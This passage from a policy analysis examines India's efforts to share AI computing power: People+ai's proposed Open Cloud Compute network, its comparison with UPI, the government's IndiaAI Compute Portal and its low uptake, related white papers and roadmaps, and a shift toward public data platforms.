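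A single small centre can still train useful models. The study's example is Qure.ai, whose software looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The company began training a model of nearly 8 billion parameters on about 40 gaming-class GPUs, with support from a micro data centre in Mumbai.

The study estimates that a 300-kilowatt centre could hold nearly 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 0.4 quadrillion calculations a second each, around 40% of their rated speed, the chips could train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in about a month. But Mohanty noted that Meta expected to have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by 2025, about 2,000 times as many. OCC could have served companies adapting open models or training specialised ones, but not those trying to catch up with the leading laboratories.

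The case for inference also has a weakness, because some inference doesn't need a data centre. Qure.ai's model takes a minute to analyse a scan on one ordinary Intel processor, and the company has run its software offline on a single laptop in remote parts of Africa.

Being close to the customer is also less valuable than the study suggests. The study cites measurements in which 58% of users could reach a nearby small server in under 10 milliseconds, while 29% could reach a large cloud that quickly. A few milliseconds may matter for an alarm that detects fire from camera footage, but someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot to write an answer would not notice them.

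Still, Mohanty heard that most Indian start-ups used compute for inference, so OCC was at least aiming at the larger group of customers.

### The comparison with UPI

OCC's supporters called it a "UPI moment" for computing, a phrase that BloombergQuint's *UPI Moment For Compute, An Indian Fintech LLM, Sarvam's First Demo* attributes to unnamed experts. Computing is harder to standardise than payments, however. A rupee is worth the same in every bank, and a UPI message only has to identify the two parties and the amount, whereas an hour of computing varies with the chip, the memory, the network and the provider's competence. The central bank also supervises the banks on UPI, while India had no standard for recognising a micro data centre.

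UPI also connected banks that already held people's money, whereas OCC would have had to attract the investment to build most of its suppliers, which would have depended on scarce foreign chips. Mandi and colleagues write that Nvidia does not seem to sell directly to micro data centres, which buy through companies such as Dell. OCC could have reduced the hyperscalers' hold on Indian customers, but it would not have addressed Samdub's complaint about who makes the chips.

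An open protocol did not prevent concentration in UPI. PhonePe handled 45.1% of UPI payments in October 2026 and Google Pay 31.9%, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). NPCI announced in November 2020 that no app should handle more than 30%, and that an app at the limit would have to stop signing up new users. It has twice extended the deadline for existing apps, which is now 31 December 2026, and people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that a third extension was likely.

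The two apps' combined share has nonetheless fallen from 85.1% to 77% in two years, without the cap taking effect. PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, argues that the company's size deters nobody, because 600 million Indians have yet to join UPI and newcomers face no barrier to entry. Nigam has an obvious interest in saying so, but rivals have gained ground. They lack income, however. Business Standard reports that merchant fees, which have yet to return to UPI, were expected to give smaller apps money to find customers.

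Providers on OCC would have had income from the start, since customers pay for computing, but they would have had more trouble winning customers than UPI apps do. A UPI user can change apps in minutes and keep the same bank account. A company leaving Amazon or Google has to move its data, perhaps pay egress charges, and replace any software that works only on its old cloud. Two apps can hold 77% of the UPI market even though switching is almost free, so common interfaces alone were unlikely to reduce the hyperscalers' dominance by much.

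A cap would also have been harder to apply because a network built on Beckn's model has no central switch for measuring each company's share.

UPI's record is more encouraging for small providers than for small apps. A small bank's customers can receive money from anyone who uses PhonePe, however large PhonePe becomes. Similarly, a small data centre on OCC could have reached customers through a dominant app, as long as the app didn't list the data centre's offers far below those of bigger companies.

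### What became of OCC

In March 2024 Lall said that the network was not yet operating and that Oracle, NeevCloud and Vigyanlabs had yet to join, although Global Biz Outlook reported that Oracle and NeevCloud had agreed in principle. The timeline on the project's GitHub page ends in June 2024. That September, the micro data centre study still described OCC as a "concept".

By then People+ai was asking the government for much more help. On the GitHub page, it had acknowledged government support but made private business the primary focus. In the study, People+ai asked the government to give micro data centres the legal status of infrastructure, which centres of at least 5 megawatts already had. It also asked the government to send them 15% to 20% of its own computing work and eventually to spend half of its data centre budget on them.

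No record of a live transaction on OCC had come to light by December 2026.

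## How the approach entered Indian AI policy, 2024 to 2026

While People+ai was recruiting partners for Open Cloud Compute, the Indian government was planning its own marketplace. On 7 March 2024, two months before People+ai launched its network, the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees). More than 4,500 crore of this was for compute, according to Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission*.

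The government soon began to describe the programme as digital public infrastructure. "For AI, we are taking the digital public infrastructure approach," the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said on 3 July 2024, according to Inc42's *India Will Engage Startups For AI-Centric Digital Public Infrastructure* (2024). He promised a "public platform" that would give everyone access to datasets, protocols, legal frameworks and computing power. He said the government would invest in the platform and work with private companies to provide at least 10,000 GPUs. Inc42's account of the speech does not mention any requirement that these companies follow a common open protocol.

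### How the compute portal works

The IndiaAI Compute Portal opened in March 2025. Private companies bid for the right to supply processors through it. The lowest bid for each type of processor sets its price, and companies that join later must match or undercut that price. By March 2025 the successful bidders had offered 14,517 GPUs at an average of 115 rupees an hour, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), a reply to a question in parliament. The government pays up to 40% of the bill for eligible customers, which brings the average price down to about 65 rupees, as Lokmat Times (2026) reported.

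To apply, a start-up needs official recognition, experience in AI, and either 5 million rupees in annual revenue or 10 million in funding, according to IndiaAI, which runs the portal. Small businesses, researchers and government bodies can also apply. Applicants describe their technical plan, its expected effect and the machines they need. Requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours get automatic approval. A committee considers larger requests once a month, so those applicants wait two to six weeks, depending on when they apply.

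A start-up using one GPU for three months to answer shoppers' questions in Kannada would need about 2,200 GPU-hours. It would avoid the committee and pay around 140,000 rupees at the average subsidised price. A company training a model on 100 GPUs would pass the 5,000-hour limit in just over two days.

In March 2026 the portal had 38,231 GPUs, and the government had approved 190 projects. Government bodies ran 78 of them, and start-ups and small businesses ran 46. By August the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a news agency report on another reply to parliament. It is unclear what those hours cover, and they may leave out the largest projects. Sarvam, a start-up that builds language models, received 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Outlook Business' *Govt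 Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, and those chips alone could use 9.3 million hours in about three months.

Use has lagged well behind capacity. According to the Takshashila Institution, the portal had just over 300 users in February 2026, when fewer than two-fifths of the GPUs were in use. In October a senior official said "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", quoted in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government therefore planned to let suppliers sell to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates until Indian demand picked up.

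The government also planned to guarantee income for suppliers in the next round of bidding, which would add 10,000 GPUs. It would buy five years of GPU time from the winners and pass it on to applicants. If it paid the earlier average of 115 rupees for every hour, it would spend about 5,000 crore rupees, roughly the mission's whole compute budget, before counting any payments from users.

### The portal compared with an open network

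On the portal, unlike on Open Cloud Compute, the government chooses the suppliers, holds prices to the lowest bid and decides which customers qualify.

The government's control solves two problems that People+ai had left open. Officials assess the bidders first, so customers don't have to judge an unfamiliar provider themselves. In the first round, officials accepted 10 of 19 applicants, according to Inc42's *Govt Launches Compute Portal & AIKosha To Supercharge India’s AI Ambitions*. The subsidy also gives suppliers a reason to join, because it attracts customers who could not otherwise afford their services.

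The portal does less to help customers change suppliers. Takshashila objects that it has no standard open APIs, so a start-up that moves its software from one supplier to another may have to redo some of the setup. Open Cloud Compute was meant to avoid this extra work through common interfaces. The portal is a shared place to buy computing, but it falls short of the interoperability that India's own definition of DPI requires.

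The subsidy also makes an open network harder to start. A provider outside the portal would have to charge customers the full cost while competing with a subsidized price of 65 rupees an hour. Some companies could take part in both schemes. Tata Communications, for example, was a partner in Open Cloud Compute and supplies GPUs to the portal.

### A white paper closer to People+ai's plan

On 29 December 2025, the government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser published a more open design in a white paper, *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025). Animesh Jain, the policy fellow who wrote it, wants compute, datasets and models to reach people outside the big companies and cities. The paper proposes a set of shared parts that many organisations could use, and rejects the idea of a single platform.

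Jain would begin with directories, registries, common descriptions of data and rules for requesting access, and add "coordinated compute-exchange mechanisms" later. People+ai had planned to build its network in a similar order. A compute exchange could make the portal much more like Open Cloud Compute, particularly if it accepted providers that had not won a government tender.

Jain doesn't name anyone to run the exchange, and the paper is not formal policy, so it doesn't require suppliers to adopt a protocol. Jain also warns that interoperability is hard to achieve and that a badly designed system could create new bottlenecks for small institutions.

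Jain's terms are confusing in places. He counts "subsidised compute clouds" as digital public goods, although people can't copy and reuse an hour of GPU time.

### The NITI Aayog roadmap

Four months later, NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, set out a wider plan in *DPI@2047 for Viksit Bharat* (2026). The plan recommends using DPI to change eight areas of Indian life, including farming, health care, education and small business. It recommends that the states lead, beginning with trials in farming and small business in 2026 and 2027.

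NITI Aayog recommends open training data, affordable computing, AI models suited to Indian conditions and tools for testing AI safety. It also calls for speech and translation systems that any public body or company can build into its services. A shopkeeper could then ask in her own language how to file a tax return and hear the next step.

NITI Aayog does not think the government has to run all of this, citing UPI and the account aggregators, which the state regulates but does not run. This leaves room for an independent network of computing suppliers. In its recommendations on compute, however, NITI Aayog points to the IndiaAI Mission and asks for simple sign-up, low prices and clear terms of service, without requiring an open protocol.

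### How much did Bhojwani influence policy?

Indian officials were discussing shared AI infrastructure before Bhojwani became head of People+ai in June 2023. In 2018 NITI Aayog's national AI strategy proposed an "AI commons" of standard datasets, tools and platforms, as Jain notes. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, describes several later steps. In 2019 an expert group at the IT ministry proposed a national platform for AI resources. In January 2020 NITI Aayog proposed AIRAWAT, a government computing centre for AI, which opened in 2023 with 656 GPUs. A draft policy in 2022 called data collected by the government a "public good".

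Bhashini, which the IT ministry launched in 2022, is the clearest early example of what people in Bhojwani's field later called AI as digital public infrastructure (DPI). It collects speech and text in Indian languages so that start-ups and public bodies can build translation and voice services. The AI Now Institute describes it as DPI for language data.

The plan for a shared stock of GPUs also came before Nilekani and Bhojwani's essay. In October 2023 a working group at the IT ministry proposed a cluster of 25,000 GPUs, to be built with private companies. Neither Bhojwani nor People+ai originated the idea, though he could have helped popularise it or encouraged officials to act on it.

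People+ai's more distinctive proposal was to connect independent suppliers through an open network. The portal doesn't do this, and Jain's compute exchange is the nearest official equivalent. Jain thanks EkStep colleagues for comments and cites a November 2025 post by Shalini Kapoor and Tanvi Lall on People+ai's website. This is evidence that Jain was in contact with Bhojwani's organisation and read its work. But the citation supports only a general remark about India's experience with digital systems, and Jain does not mention Bhojwani.

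The evidence of influence is stronger for NITI Aayog's roadmap, but it points to Bhojwani's colleagues, as he is not listed among the contributors. The three members of the expert council were Nilekani, Shankar Maruwada of EkStep and Pramod Varma, who was chief architect of Aadhaar and helped create Beckn. Two of the five lead contributors and three of the other contributors, including Kapoor, came from EkStep.

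Some of the ideas closely match the 2023 essay. NITI Aayog warns against technology looking for a problem, wants India to lead in AI use cases, and cites a 2025 article by Nilekani in *The Economist*. Bhojwani made the same arguments, but Nilekani was a more senior advocate and advised NITI Aayog directly. The published texts are not enough to separate Bhojwani's influence from Nilekani's, though drafts or correspondence could show what Bhojwani contributed.

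### Delays and dependence on American chips

Takshashila's complaint about slow approvals is plausible but hard to test. Small requests don't go through the committee, and officials attribute the idle GPUs to weak demand. Slow approvals may themselves be lowering the recorded demand, since a company that can't wait six weeks for an answer may rent computers elsewhere and never appear in the portal's figures. A survey of companies that chose not to apply would help settle this.

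Takshashila proposes vouchers that customers could spend on any cloud with open APIs, provided they publish the models and datasets they produce. This would turn subsidised work into digital public goods, which Bhojwani has encouraged developers to create. Companies building foundation models with the mission's support currently keep the intellectual property.

Takshashila lists Amazon's cloud and Microsoft's Azure among the possible providers, so the vouchers could send Indian public money to the companies that Open Cloud Compute was meant to challenge. The government could exclude them, but customers would then lose some of the choice that makes vouchers attractive.

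Takshashila Institution's *The Case for Open Compute Architecture* argues that paying for Nvidia chips makes India more dependent on American companies and American export law. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips made up at least 77% of the GPUs in the first round of bidding. The portal also offers chips from AMD, Intel and Amazon, which are American companies too.

Takshashila accepts that subsidising advanced chips helps in the short run. For the longer term, it recommends open tools for designing chips and public clusters that can use hardware from any manufacturer. These measures would make it easier to adopt good Indian chips if they became available, but would not provide them now. Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* acknowledges that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". If the government stopped subsidising American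 chips today, start-ups would have far fewer chips to rent.

### Who benefits from public AI, and who controls it?

The AI Now Institute argued in early 2024 that sharing computing power through partnerships with business would leave the existing balance of power largely intact. The list of suppliers supports this, since it includes large, established businesses: Reliance's Jio Platforms, the Hiranandani property group's Yotta, and Tata Communications. However, smaller cloud companies have also won bids.

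Start-ups and researchers have gained access to cheaper computing, but much of the early subsidy money went to one company, Sarvam. Its award was 98.7 crore rupees when the government had paid out about 112 crore in GPU subsidies, according to Outlook Business.

Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reported that the government was set to take between 1% and 2% of Sarvam in return for subsidised computing. At the $1.5 billion valuation in the report, that stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. It would give the public some of the profit, but a stake that small would give the government little control over how Sarvam uses its models.

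Vipra asks who controls DPI in general. She calls UPI "quasi-public" at best, but defends it because it prevents any one company from owning India's payment protocol. She wants the government to use DPI against monopolies while increasing public control. Her position is therefore closer to Bhojwani's than Samdub's is.

Vipra disagrees more sharply about starting with use cases, arguing that this approach still begins with technology even when its supporters claim to begin with people's problems. Her example is Agri Stack, the government's collection of farm databases and platforms, which relies on flawed land records. Improving the database does not settle who owns a disputed field, and it may make an unfair record harder to challenge. NITI Aayog has since made "problem-first" a design principle, but it recommends DPI in all eight areas it chose, which suggests that it chose the method in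 advance.

In 2024, she also advised the government to wait for better evidence before spending heavily on computing power for generative AI. AI has become far more capable since then, which weakens her doubts about its usefulness. The idle GPUs still support her advice to match spending to demand.

IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, co-hosted a discussion on control over data alongside the AI Impact Summit, which India held in February 2026. The other hosts were the Australian government, the Global Solutions Initiative and the Project Liberty Institute. In *Steering DPI & AI Innovation Towards Public Value Maximisation* (IT for Change, 2026), the hosts asked who produces the data behind public systems, who controls it and who profits. They worried that governments could become locked into one company's technology, and wanted citizens to help design and govern these systems. The summit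 was a diplomatic meeting, and the discussion had no power to set rules for Indian suppliers.

India's data platforms address only part of this concern. AIKosh, the IndiaAI Mission's collection of datasets and models, lets contributors decide who may use their data. The southern state of Telangana runs an exchange that lets organisations work with one another's data without moving the raw records. These arrangements protect the organisations that hold the data, but they don't by themselves give a vote to the farmers or patients the data describes.

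### People+ai turns to public data

By 2026 People+ai was aiming to build public data platforms for AI, which brought it closer to Nilekani's priorities. At the Global Technology Summit in December 2023, where People+ai presented its plan for compute, Nilekani had argued that India should organise its data so that developers could use it with any model.

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, makes an economic case for the same change. He argues that computing gets cheaper each year without the Indian government's help, while data in India's many languages will remain scarce unless someone pays to collect it. Start-ups can't always wait for prices to fall, but thousands of GPUs are idle, so spending another rupee on data may well help them more than spending it on chips.

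People+ai is entering a field where the government is already active. By December 2025 AIKosh held 5,722 datasets and 251 models from 54 organisations, and Telangana aimed to prepare 2,000 datasets for AI within five years. These totals are a poor measure of quality, since a few hundred hours of well-transcribed speech in a neglected language could be more useful to a developer than hundreds of old spreadsheets.

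Data fits the comparison with UPI better than computing does, because any number of developers can use a dataset at once. But persuading its owners to share it is difficult. A bank that joined UPI gave its customers a useful service, whereas a hospital that shares its records takes on privacy risks and may get nothing back. NITI Aayog recommends incentives for organisations that release data, support for businesses that combine and clean it, and terms of use that regulators in each sector oversee. If those businesses succeed, a few of them could dominate the supply of Indian data, as PhonePe and Google Pay dominate payments.
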